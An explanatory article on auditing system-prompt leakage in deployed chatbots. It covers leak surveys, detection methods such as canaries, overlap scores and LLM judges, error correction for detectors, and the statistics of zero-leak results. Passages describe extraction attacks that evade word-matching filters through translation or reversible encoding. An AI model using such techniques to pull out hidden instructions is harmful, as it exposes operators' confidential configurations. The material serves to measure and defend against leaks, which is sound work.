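# Statistical auditing of system-prompt leakage in deployed chat systems

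## System prompts, leaks and what an audit can measure

A system prompt is text, normally hidden from users, that an operator (the company or developer running a chatbot) places before the user's first message. It sets the role the language model should play, the subjects it should keep to and the requests it should refuse. A leak is a reply, or a set of replies in one conversation, that discloses protected content of the system prompt, as judged by a stated criterion. Security writers also call this prompt extraction.

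A leakage audit works by sampling. The auditor sends the chatbot some messages and labels each reply as a leak or not. Most of the difficulty is in generalizing from those replies to messages that nobody sent.

A hypothetical online shop runs a chatbot that answers questions about orders, deliveries and returns. Its system prompt gives the bot a name and a tone and sets out the returns policy. It also lets the bot offer ten per cent off to anyone who threatens to cancel, a rule the shop would rather customers did not know. The prompt ends with an instruction to keep all of this confidential. An auditor tests the bot in ten languages and sees no leak, and the shop wants to know what it can conclude.

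### Why a model can repeat its system prompt

When a customer types a question, the shop's software assembles a request from the system prompt, the earlier messages and the new one. It may also add passages from a document store or descriptions of tools that the model can call. The model reads the request as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and produces its reply one token at a time, with each choice depending on everything earlier in the sequence. The system prompt is therefore available at every step, in the same form as the customer's question. The software sends it again with every new message, so each reply could leak it.

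Labels in the sequence mark which text came from the operator and which from the user, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes them as conventions with no architectural separation behind them. Developers train their models to put the operator's instruction above the user's when the two conflict, a ranking that researchers call the instruction hierarchy. This training makes models more robust, but the ranking is still a learned tendency that some inputs defeat. The shop's confidentiality instruction depends on the same tendency, because it is text in the same sequence as the customer's messages.

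A database access list can let a program use a record while barring a reader from seeing it. Eric (2026), in *Hidden Context Exposure*, a practitioner's post in Chinese, contrasts this with language models, where no setting lets a model use a passage while making it unable to output that passage. The only firm guarantee comes from the software that builds the request, because text it leaves out cannot appear in the reply.

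### What operators write in them

Some developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic does so for its Claude apps, and xAI has put those of its Grok chatbot on GitHub. Other prompts become public when outsiders extract and post them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues point to public repositories that hold the system prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, including the instructions that connect the model to its tools. A simple assistant's prompt may be a single paragraph, while Anthropic's published prompts run well past a thousand words.

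The best count of contents comes from Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, who tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms, got more than 80 per cent of them to leak, and then read what had come out. Every leaked system prompt contained what they call functional logic, the task description and operating rules from which a competitor could rebuild the application. Much smaller shares contained anything else of interest:

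| Content of the leaked system prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Functional logic | all |
| Workflow details, such as how the application calls its tools | 5.1% |
| Content from private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal data (names, phone numbers, home addresses) | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as keys and private service addresses | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for resisting attacks on the model | 0.8% |

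Roughly one in sixty leaked system prompts contains credentials. In one popular travel-planning application, the developer had written the key for a mapping service into the prompt, so a single leak would let a stranger run up usage on the developer's account. The one-in-sixty rate describes only applications whose prompts leaked. Applications that resisted extraction may contain credentials less often, since their developers may also have been more careful to keep keys elsewhere.

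### Whether a leak does harm

Many operators treat their system prompts as proprietary. Yang and colleagues compare the system prompt to the program logic of ordinary software, and about 52 per cent of the leaking applications in their survey had explicit instructions against disclosure. All six platforms acknowledged the findings, but only Alibaba and Baidu gave them a formal rating, which was medium severity in both cases. 0DIN's *Security boundary*, an entry in the taxonomy of a bug-bounty programme for AI models, rates prompt extraction "Low" but notes that some companies want the text kept secret to preserve a competitive advantage or protect sensitive configurations.

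Other operators use the system prompt as protection. They write limits and permissions into it and rely on customers not knowing them, or on the model enforcing them. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), which publishes a widely used list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, tells operators to treat the system prompt as neither a secret nor a safeguard. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its system prompt. An attacker who reads the figure may find a way round it. OWASP considers this disclosure a lesser fault than relying on a language model to enforce the limit. It says ordinary software outside the model should check the amount every time. It also advises keeping keys and passwords in systems that the model does not read directly.

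The 2026 edition of the list widens the category. The announcement (OWASP, 2026) describes new rankings and evidence from thousands of real incidents but does not list the ten categories. The new name, "hidden context exposure", comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project. The article extends the risk to developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy text that the model receives but the user does not. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* confirms that this is the old system-prompt category renamed, and Eric, who reports the same name, lists it as number eight. The advice is also slightly stricter. According to SC Media, developers should assume that outsiders can discover hidden context and should never rely on it alone to enforce a policy.

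OWASP's argument is hard to rebut for credentials and permissions. If a shop keeps a payment key in its system prompt, the remedy is to remove the key whatever an audit finds, and a low leak rate is mostly false comfort. The argument is weaker for an operator who just doesn't want competitors to copy six months of careful wording, or customers to learn about a discount. Disclosure itself harms that operator, even with every security check in the right place, so a measured leak rate is useful information.

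OWASP also notes that attackers who never see the exact wording can work out many of the rules by using the chatbot and watching what it does, which limits what any audit can deliver even to the first kind of shop. A customer who threatens to cancel and receives ten per cent off has learned the shop's discount rule, though the bot has done exactly as instructed. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* reports in its abstract that replies that never quote hidden text can still carry statistical signals about it, enough for an adversary to infer sensitive information. No tester could label a single reply as a leak in that sense. An audit cannot cover everything an attacker might infer, so it needs a declaration of what is protected. The shop might protect the wording of its system prompt and any statement of the discount rule, but leave out the returns policy, which is already on its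 website.

### Three questions that auditors run together

The messages that testers send are also called prompts. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 of these test prompts. Most chat systems choose each token partly at random, so the same test prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a leak the next. Each test prompt therefore has a per-prompt leak probability, the chance that sending it to the same system again produces a leak. This probability is zero for some prompts and may be close to one for others.

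Someone who wants to know whether the chatbot is "safe" could be asking any of these:

- **Existence.** Does any prompt on the list have a leak probability above zero?
- **Average.** How often does a test drawn from the list produce a leak?
- **Worst case.** Does every prompt on the list stay below some limit, say 1 per cent?

The average has a precise definition. The auditor declares a test population, the set of prompts (or conversations) from which the tests come, together with a weight for each that fixes how often it should be drawn. Write *w*₁, *w*₂, … for the weights, which add up to one, and *p*₁, *p*₂, … for the per-prompt leak probabilities. The leak rate is then

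*L* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

which is the probability that one test drawn from the population produces a leak. With equal weights it is the plain average of the *p*'s. In the same notation the existence question is whether the largest *p* exceeds zero, and the worst-case question is whether the largest *p* stays under the limit. (Prompts with a weight of zero are not in the population at all.)

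Suppose now that 10 of the 1,000 prompts leak half the time and the other 990 never leak, with equal weights. The leak rate is 10/1,000 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent, and the worst case is 50 per cent. An operator could accurately report a leak rate of 0.5 per cent, even though a user who sends one of the ten leaking prompts twice has a 75 per cent chance of at least one leak.

Quite different chatbots can also have the same average as this one. If each of the 1,000 prompts leaked with probability 0.5 per cent, the leak rate would still be 0.5 per cent, and so would the worst case. If five prompts always leaked and the rest never did, the leak rate would also be 0.5 per cent, but the worst case would be 100 per cent.

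The average leak rate *L* only weakly limits the worst case. Since no term in the sum can exceed the total, a prompt of weight *w* has a leak probability of at most *L*/*w*. On a list of 1,000 equally weighted prompts, each prompt's leak probability is therefore at most 1,000 times the average, which is no restriction when the average is 0.5 per cent. To rule out, from the average alone, any prompt leaking more than a tenth of the time, the auditor would need to know that the average was below 0.01 per cent. A longer list would require a still lower average.

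One confirmed leak proves that a chatbot can leak its system prompt, but replies without a leak never quite prove that it can't. Red-teamers, who search for failures by trying things and adapting, mostly test whether a leak is possible, and their results are easy to misread as rates. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues planted a secret code in the system prompts of 363 models and got 296 of them, about 82 per cent, to disclose it. That is the share of models for which at least one attempt worked, and they state that they are not estimating a population rate. The figure of more than 80 per cent from Yang and colleagues is likewise a share of applications. Neither figure means that 80 per cent of messages produce a leak, and a chatbot in the leaking group might leak on one prompt in a thousand.

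### The rate depends on whose messages they are

A leak rate describes a chatbot on a particular test population. A small experiment in Eric's post illustrates this. He invented a hidden policy with three facts and placed it, in turn, in four parts of the request to a single model running on his own machine: the system instructions, a block marked as developer instructions, a retrieved reference note, and the description of a tool. For each position he sent two kinds of message, one asking only for a summary of public material and the other also asking for the hidden policy. He ran each five times with different random seeds, giving 20 runs of each kind. He decided beforehand to count a reply as a leak if it correctly gave at least two of the three facts.

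None of the 20 ordinary requests produced a leak. Of the 20 requests for the policy, 19 did.

The model and the hidden text were the same in both groups. The experiment is small, and twenty runs without a leak are weak evidence that ordinary requests never cause one. Eric warns that the zeros do not establish any security boundary. Still, the gap between 0 and 19 leaks is far too wide to be chance, so it would be misleading for an audit to report either number as the model's single leak rate.

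An operator can combine the two rates if it knows what share of its messages are extraction attempts. With Eric's figures, if one message in a thousand to the shop's chatbot is an extraction attempt, the leak rate over all traffic is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.95, or about 0.1 per cent. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, it can expect nine or ten leaks daily. The rate over extraction attempts alone is 95 per cent. The operator can use the rate over all traffic to estimate how often the discount rule leaks, but the rate over extraction attempts is more useful for estimating how long a determined person would need to get it.

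The shop can sample ordinary traffic from its own logs and weight each kind of request by how often it appears. Hostile requests have no such natural population. Yang and colleagues gathered theirs from open-source security communities, which is a sensible source, but any such list includes only what its compilers had seen by the day they stopped collecting. A leak rate over the list is well defined as long as the auditor states what is on it and how much each entry weighs. It is not a leak rate for attackers in general, because an attacker who reads a refusal can reword the request instead of choosing another from a list.

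### Testing a model and testing a service

The same care applies to the system under test. Eric worked with a bare model, so he could fix the exact model file, the version of the software that ran it, the sampling temperature (how random the choice of each token is) and the seeds. Anyone with the same components could repeat his runs. An auditor who tests the shop's chatbot through its website controls none of these components.

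A deployed service has parts that a bare model lacks, and these can raise or lower the leak rate. OWASP recommends an independent system that inspects replies before the user sees them. If the shop has such a filter, the model may reveal the discount rule without the customer ever seeing it, so a test of the bare model would overstate the service's leak rate. If the model leaked on 0.5 per cent of tests and the filter stopped nine leaks in ten, customers would see leaks on 0.05 per cent. Other parts add risk. Documents fetched into the request can contain text that influences the model, and tool descriptions are also hidden text that could leak. If the service remembers earlier chats, the same test prompt may have a different leak probability for a new customer than for a returning one.

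The service can also change during the audit. The operator can edit the system prompt without telling the auditor, and the supplier can replace the model under the same name, perhaps without telling even the operator. Either change can alter every per-prompt leak probability at once. If an unannounced update happens during a three-week audit, the results describe a mixture of two systems in unknown proportions. The auditor can limit the damage by keeping the test period short, spreading the languages evenly through it, and recording the date and time of every message. Testing the service is still the right choice when the shop wants to know what its customers can obtain. Testing a bare model suits other purposes, such as comparing two candidate models under identical conditions before either goes live.

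### The shop's audit

In the shop's case, the auditor tests the live service, filters included, from new accounts with no memory of earlier chats. The system prompt holds no credentials, and the protected content is its wording and the discount rule. The single-turn test population is a large list of extraction requests in ten languages. Each language gets a tenth of the total weight, split equally among its requests.

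The auditor draws 30 distinct prompts at random from each language and sends each one once, in a fresh chat, for a total of 300 single-turn tests. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. The auditor also draws five conversations per language, 50 in all, from a separate population of scripted five-turn conversations. A conversation counts as a leak if its replies, taken together, disclose protected content. The auditor finds no leak in either set.

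That result cannot rule out the existence of a prompt that causes a leak, because the auditor sent only a small part of the list. It is also almost no evidence about the worst case, because a prompt that causes a leak half the time has an even chance of producing none when sent once. It is evidence about the average, but the 300 tests and the 50 conversations provide different amounts of evidence about different populations. All of this assumes that the auditor would have recognised a leak in any of the ten languages.

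## Deciding whether a reply is a leak

A customer could learn the shop's discount rule from a reply that quotes or paraphrases it. The bot might also mention a discount without saying how to get it, or state the whole rule in Finnish to someone who wrote in English, or in a simple code that the customer can undo. The auditor needs a detector, which is any rule, model or person that labels replies as leaks or non-leaks. A detector that works well on quotations may fail on all the other forms.

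The auditor needs to decide whether a partial disclosure counts as a leak before running any detector, because seeing the replies first will tend to influence the decision. A bot might say that it has some flexibility on price for unhappy customers. That is a leak if the shop protects the existence of the discount, but not if it protects only the figure. In his experiment, Eric decided in advance that a reply had to contain two of his three invented facts to count as a leak. The shop could count any reply that links a threat to cancel with a price cut, with or without the figure.

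### Planted strings

A canary is a unique invented string that the operator plants in the system prompt. If it appears in a reply and the tester never typed it, the model must have copied it from the prompt. The secret codes that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues planted in 363 models were canaries. A plain text search can detect a canary, and it works much the same in every language because a model that translates its instructions will usually copy a nonsense string unchanged.

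A canary search can miss most leaks. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, compared several detectors on 1,000 labelled pieces of text from systems in which AI agents pass sensitive data to one another. The canary search produced no false alarms but found only 8 per cent of the leaks, partly because they had planted canaries among only some of the sensitive data, and much of the rest was ordinary facts in plain language. The shop's discount rule is also an ordinary fact in plain language. A canary beside it would appear if the bot recited the whole paragraph, but probably not if the bot explained the rule to a customer.

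Planting a canary also requires the operator's help, and it means testing a slightly different system prompt from the one customers normally get. For the shop, these are minor drawbacks. A reply that contains the canary needs no further evidence to count as a leak, so it makes sense to plant one and treat the number of hits as a minimum count of leaks.

### Overlap with the known text

An auditor who has the system prompt can compare each reply with it directly. The strictest version is the exact match that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, used, in which every sentence of the prompt must appear word for word. A changed capital letter or an extra space is enough to defeat it, so they added a looser measure, ROUGE-L recall. To compute it, find the longest common subsequence of the two texts, which is the longest run of words that occurs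 in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then divide its length by the length of the system prompt:

ROUGE-L recall = (words in the longest common subsequence) / (words in the system prompt).

Strictly, the units are tokens. A 2023 study counted a reply as a leak when the result reached 0.9, and *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) used the same threshold.

Suppose the shop's rule is "Offer ten per cent off to anyone who threatens to cancel", which is 11 words. The reply "I can offer ten per cent off to a customer who threatens to cancel" shares ten of them in order, so its recall is 10/11, or 0.91, and it counts as a leak. The reply "If you tell me you're leaving, I can take a tenth off" shares only the word "off", so its recall is 0.09, though the customer has learned just as much.

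The choice between the strict and the loose rule can matter more than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues tested a small Llama 2 model on one collection of 153 prompts that assign the model a role. With the same requests, they recovered 14 per cent of the prompts by exact match and 77 per cent by the 0.9 rule.

Scoring a reply against the whole system prompt works poorly for partial leaks. If the shop's prompt is 400 words long, a reply that quotes the 11-word discount rule exactly and nothing else scores 11/400, or under 3 per cent. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because recall doesn't penalise length, and a long harmless reply will share many words like "the" and "to" with the prompt in the same order. It is better to score each protected passage separately. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a memory-saving technique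 affects instruction-following, does this for the two parts of its system prompts. It reports one recall score against the task instructions and another against the sentence forbidding disclosure, with no cut-off for either.

Word-matching detectors miss leaks that have been translated. Jawad and Brunel tested a filter that blocks a reply if any five consecutive words match the system prompt. On one set of extraction requests, the filter cut the success rate against GPT-4.1 mini from 59 per cent to 3 per cent. When the same requests also asked for the answer in a particular language, the filter cut the rate only from 59 to 48 per cent. An auditor who relied on five-word matches would have missed most of those leaks.

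Encoding can also hide a leak. Zhang and colleagues got past a five-word filter by having the model disguise its output in reversible ways, and recovered between 68 and 80 per cent of the prompts from the largest Llama 2 model. They succeeded far less often with a small one, which followed the disguise instructions poorly.

Unlike a filter, an auditor chose the test prompts, so they know which ones ask for a translated or encoded reply and can reverse the transformation before scoring. For replies in other languages, the auditor has to either translate the reply back into the system prompt's language or compare it with a translation of the protected passages. Neither method gives word-for-word agreement, so the 0.9 threshold is too strict for translated text.

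### A language model as judge

Paraphrase and translation change the words but keep the meaning, so auditors now commonly use a second language model, called a judge, to compare the reply with the protected text and decide whether it is a leak. Jawad and Brunel applied both a judge and the 0.9 overlap rule to the same replies. With politely worded requests and no defence in place, the overlap rule flagged no leaks from GPT-5 mini, while the judge flagged leaks in 54 per cent of attempts. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 26 per cent for the overlap rule and 78 per cent for the judge. An audit of GPT-5 mini that used only text overlap would have reported no leaks, even though the model disclosed its instructions in its own words about half the time.

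The judge can miss leaks that the overlap rule catches, though. In another of their tests, the operator had put a decoy instruction in front of the real one, and the overlap rule flagged 51 per cent of attempts on GPT-4.1 mini while the judge flagged 21 per cent. So on at least 30 per cent of attempts, the reply contained nine-tenths of the prompt's words, in order, and the judge did not flag it. Perhaps the decoy text in the replies caused the judge to miss these leaks.

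A judge's instructions also define what counts as a leak, so an auditor needs to read them as carefully as any threshold. Jawad and Brunel told their judge to answer yes if the reply contained a paraphrase of the original prompt, and no if it did not fully preserve the meaning. Under those instructions, a reply that revealed only the discount rule should get a no. To catch that leak, the shop's auditor would have to ask the judge about the rule itself.

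Some judges return a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a reply counts as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues measured error rates at different cut-offs on text that an expert had labelled. At 0.60, the judge missed 2.8 per cent of leaks and wrongly flagged 12.4 per cent of harmless passages. At 0.85, it missed 21.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent. They chose 0.72, where it missed 7.4 per cent and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent. They calibrated only in English and warn that other languages may need a different cut-off.

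### Comparing with replies produced without the prompt

Overlap scores and judges both need someone to define what counts as protected content. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) tried to avoid this by testing statistically whether a reply looks like something the model would have written without seeing the system prompt.

One method reduces each reply to a single number, the average log-probability that the model assigned to the reply's tokens given the system prompt, the question and the preceding text. The operator first computes this number for many replies produced with the system prompt and many produced without it, which gives two distributions. For a new reply, the detector divides the density of its number under the "with" distribution by the density under the "without" distribution. If the ratio is low, the reply looks like one written without the prompt and the detector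 passes it. If the ratio is high, the detector flags it as a leak.

The test assumes that the reply leaks (the null hypothesis) unless there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. With the setting that Jiang and colleagues chose, a reply that leaks should pass as clean only 5 per cent of the time. They call this mistake a "false positive", a term that would usually mean flagging a clean reply as a leak.

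The drawback of this design is that replies written with the prompt also differ from those written without it for legitimate reasons. The shop's bot gives its name, keeps to its tone and applies the returns policy because its system prompt includes those instructions, so a test for any trace of the prompt is liable to flag the bot for doing its job. When Yang and colleagues retested PromptKeeper in 2026 on system prompts from public collections, harmless replies varied much more than the method assumes, which led to more false alarms. PromptKeeper replaces each flagged reply with one written under a generic prompt, so the false alarms made the service less useful. On a ten-point scale of usefulness, three models scored between 4.0 and 5.6 with PromptKeeper, and between 6.0 and 7.6 when the operator had only added defensive wording to the prompt.

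The shop's auditor could not use the method anyway, because it requires the probability of every token in the reply, which commercial providers generally don't release. Jiang and colleagues had to evaluate the method on open models for this reason.

More recent work uses token probabilities to assess the incoming request. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, append a short sentence announcing a disclosure to the user's message and measure the probability the model assigns to it. A small classifier turns those probabilities into a risk score. In tests on eleven open models with attacks absent from the classifier's training data, the score ranked an attack above a harmless question at least 94 per cent of the time, and it remained effective when the protected text changed language. The score is useful for blocking attacks, but an auditor can't use it to count leaks, because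 the model may refuse an attack and leak nothing.

### When the auditor does not have the prompt

The shop commissioned its audit, so the auditor can read the system prompt. A researcher who tests other companies' chatbots usually can't. Of the detectors above, only the canary and the reading of token probabilities don't need the prompt as a reference text, and an operator has to plant the canary. The researcher therefore has to decide whether text that looks like a system prompt is the real one. Its plausibility is weak evidence, because language models write plausible system prompts on request.

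Without a copy of the real prompt to compare against, the usual test is consistency. If different requests, or the same request sent many times, keep producing the same text, the model is less likely to have invented it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested this idea on prompts they knew. They trained a small model to estimate, from the agreement among many extractions, how much of the real prompt a given extraction contained. When its confidence was at least 90 per cent, the extraction was genuine more than 90 per cent of the time for most models they examined, and 80 per cent of the time for the weakest. These figures are encouraging, but they come from 2023 models that leaked most of their prompts. Where real leaks are rare, a larger share of the confident extractions would be inventions.

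The largest use of consistency is the survey by Yang and colleagues, published in June 2026. It covered OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. From each of the six platforms, they took a stratified sample of 200 applications, drawing from groups based on popularity, function and category. They sent each extraction request ten times to all 1,200 applications through the public interface, to allow for randomness in the replies.

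They had two ways to confirm a leak. Where they could find contact details, they wrote to the developer and asked whether the text was the system prompt. Otherwise they applied a rule: the suspected leak had to appear in at least seven of the ten replies to the same request, with consistent meaning. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and a case counted only if both agreed. The results, with the platforms under code letters, were:

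| Platform | Applications that leaked, of 200 | Leak rate across applications |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |

The total is 1,064 of 1,200, or 88.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues reported the problem to the applications' developers and the platforms. Alibaba and Baidu gave bounty acknowledgements and severity ratings. OpenAI states in its published policy that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly.

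The seven-in-ten rule can miss intermittent leaks. Assuming the ten attempts are independent, a request that draws out the system prompt half the time will reach seven successes only about 17 per cent of the time, while one that works nine times in ten will do so about 99 per cent of the time. The survey will therefore have counted some applications that leak intermittently as "no leak", unless another request did better on them, which probably makes its rates too low.

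The rule offers much less protection against an invention that the model repeats every time. Consistency shows that the text comes from something stable, but that could equally be the system prompt or a habit from training. A shop's chatbot without written rules might say in ten replies out of ten that its instructions are to be polite and protect customer data, because such instructions usually contain that. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of 41 models, found that 11 named the wrong company as their developer, six of them persistently. It notes that its consistency score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". If the two reviewers in the survey had only the same logs, they were no safeguard against this kind of error, whereas confirmation from the developer settles the question.

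Even a published prompt may not be a safe reference. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages, translated the results back into English and compared them with a version that was public at the time. The match was close, but the extracted text lacked three sentences and had one extra. Because all the languages gave the same text, they thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the nine days between the two versions.

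An outside auditor can do more than check for consistency, with little extra work. If the underlying model is available on its own, the auditor can send it the same requests without the application's system prompt. If the same text comes back, it is not a leak. The auditor can also check whether the bot behaves as its supposed instructions say. For example, if a shop's bot appears to disclose a ten per cent discount for customers who threaten to cancel, the auditor can threaten to cancel and see what the bot offers.

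### Measuring the detector's mistakes

Every detector makes two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe them:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true leaks that the detector flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-leaks that it passes.

To estimate the detector's sensitivity and specificity, the auditor needs a sample of replies that people have read and labeled as leaks or harmless. If the sample has 50 real leaks and the detector flags 47, the estimated sensitivity is 47/50, or 0.94. If the detector leaves 196 of 200 harmless replies unflagged, the estimated specificity is 196/200, or 0.98.

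Papers often report precision, the share of flagged replies that are real leaks, but it is a poor guide for an audit because it depends on how common leaks are. The judge used by El Yagoubi and colleagues had a precision of 0.95 on labelled text, half of which was leaks. On a chatbot that leaks in 1 per cent of replies, a judge with the same sensitivity (0.926) and specificity (0.952) would have a precision of about 0.16, so about five flags in six would be false. An expert who reviewed 100 of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues had detected agreed with 94. This is reassuring about the flags, but checking only flagged cases can't show how many leaks the detector missed.

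Measuring sensitivity requires true leaks, and nobody noticed any in the shop's audit, so the auditor has to make some. The auditor can run a private copy of the bot without the confidentiality instruction and ask it for the rule, or have fluent speakers write replies that disclose it. The set should include quotation, paraphrase, partial disclosure and encoded text in roughly the proportions that the test prompts would produce, because sensitivity differs between these forms. Nobody knows those proportions in advance, so it is wise to report the sensitivity for each form as well.

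The auditor also needs separate estimates for each language of the reply, which may differ from the language of the question. A bot may answer a Finnish question in English, for example. A pooled estimate can hide a serious failure in one language. If a detector has a sensitivity of 0.95 in nine languages and 0.40 in the tenth, the average over equal samples is about 0.90. But separate estimates require many labelled leaks. If the detector catches 47 of 50 leaks in one language, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.84 to 0.98. Even that modest precision in ten languages takes 500 labelled leaks and people who can read them.

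### Correcting the leak rate

Once the auditor knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra removes its average error from the measured rate. Flagged replies come from two places: true leaks that the detector caught and harmless replies that it wrongly flagged. Write *f* for the share of replies flagged, *L* for the true leak rate, and *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity. Then

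*f* = *Se* × *L* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *L*),

and solving for *L* gives

*L* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way as here.

Suppose a detector with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98 flags 4 per cent of replies. The corrected leak rate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6 per cent. In 1,000 replies, there would be about 26 true leaks and 40 flags. The detector would catch about 20 of the leaks, miss about five, and wrongly flag about 20 of the 974 harmless replies, so about half the flags would be false.

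When leaks are rare, the corrected leak rate depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the true specificity in this example were 0.97, the corrected rate would be 1.3 per cent, and at 0.99 it would be 3.8 per cent. Changing the sensitivity by ten times as much, to 0.70 or 0.90, only moves the estimate to 2.9 or 2.3 per cent. To estimate a specificity of 0.98 to within one percentage point, an auditor needs to label about 750 harmless replies, which are easy to find.

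The final interval has to reflect the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to do this for a different task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On a calibration sample of 164 pairs, the model's sensitivity was 61/70 (0.87) and its specificity was 91/94 (0.97). In each of 10,000 rounds, the analysis redrew the papers at random, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. The middle 95 per cent of the results formed the interval. The shop's auditor could do the same with test prompts in place of papers.

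*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is small, as it is for a detector that does little better than guessing. The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in the audited replies as in the labelled sample. An auditor has no basis for that assumption when applying estimates from English replies to Thai ones, or when reusing estimates after the shop changes its model.

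In an audit as small as the shop's, one person could read all 550 replies (300 single replies and 50 five-turn conversations). Reading whole conversations would also show whether the bot revealed the rule piece by piece. In larger audits, people can check every flagged reply. This removes the false alarms and leaves only missed leaks to correct for.

The shop's detector flagged nothing. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, the formula gives (0 + 0.98 − 1)/0.78, or −2.6 per cent, an impossible rate. A detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies would flag none of 300 in only about one audit in 430, so its specificity on these replies was almost certainly better than 0.98. The lack of flags gives no similar evidence about sensitivity, and a count of zero is weaker evidence if the detector misses leaks.

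## What zero observed leaks implies

The auditor sent the shop's chatbot 300 single-turn tests and found no leaks. The estimated leak rate is therefore zero, but a chatbot that leaked on one test in a thousand would also show no leaks in about three out of four such audits. The auditor needs an upper limit, the highest leak rate that could plausibly have produced no leaks in 300 tests.

### The zero-count bound

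Suppose the leak rate is *p* and the auditor draws each test at random from the test population, independently of the others. One test shows no leak with probability 1 − *p*. Two tests both show none with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and for *n* tests

P(no leak in *n* tests) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 300 tests, this probability falls quickly as the leak rate rises:

| Leak rate | Chance of no leak in 300 tests |
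|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

By convention, the auditor rules out any leak rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. That excludes 2 per cent easily and 1 per cent only just. The highest rate that remains, *u*, is the one at which the chance is exactly 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *u*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

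For small *u*, the zero-count bound *u* at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *u* is about −*u*, so *n* × *u* is about 3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean tests, *n* | Zero-count bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
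| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The approximation is always slightly too high, so it errs on the cautious side. The table also shows that a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) consider a detector of AI-written text that should almost never accuse a human author. They calculate that an audit would need 2,995 human documents without a single false alarm to put the detector's false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.

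C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the general method in 1934. It works for any number of events, and with zero events it reduces to the formula above. Medical researchers use the rule of three when a drug trial records no case of some side effect. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published a paper on it in 1983. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown.

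### What "95 per cent confidence" means

The 95 per cent confidence level describes how the method performs over many audits. If a chatbot's leak rate is above 0.99 per cent, an audit of 300 random tests will find a leak at least 95 per cent of the time. So an auditor who claims "below 0.99 per cent" only after an audit that finds no leaks will make that claim about at most one in twenty of the chatbots whose leak rate is higher.

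The bound doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this chatbot's leak rate is below 0.99 per cent. Suppose 1,000 shops run the audit, and all their chatbots leak at a rate of 2 per cent. About two or three shops will see no leak and report a false bound. The method has worked as promised across the 1,000 shops, yet every clean audit is misleading. How likely a particular clean audit is to be a lucky one depends on how common leaky chatbots are, which the 300 replies don't show.

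Mandap and colleagues add that the bound does not mean future tests will also be clean. If the shop's true leak rate were 0.23 per cent, an audit of 300 tests would be clean only about half the time, so a second audit that found a leak would not contradict the first.

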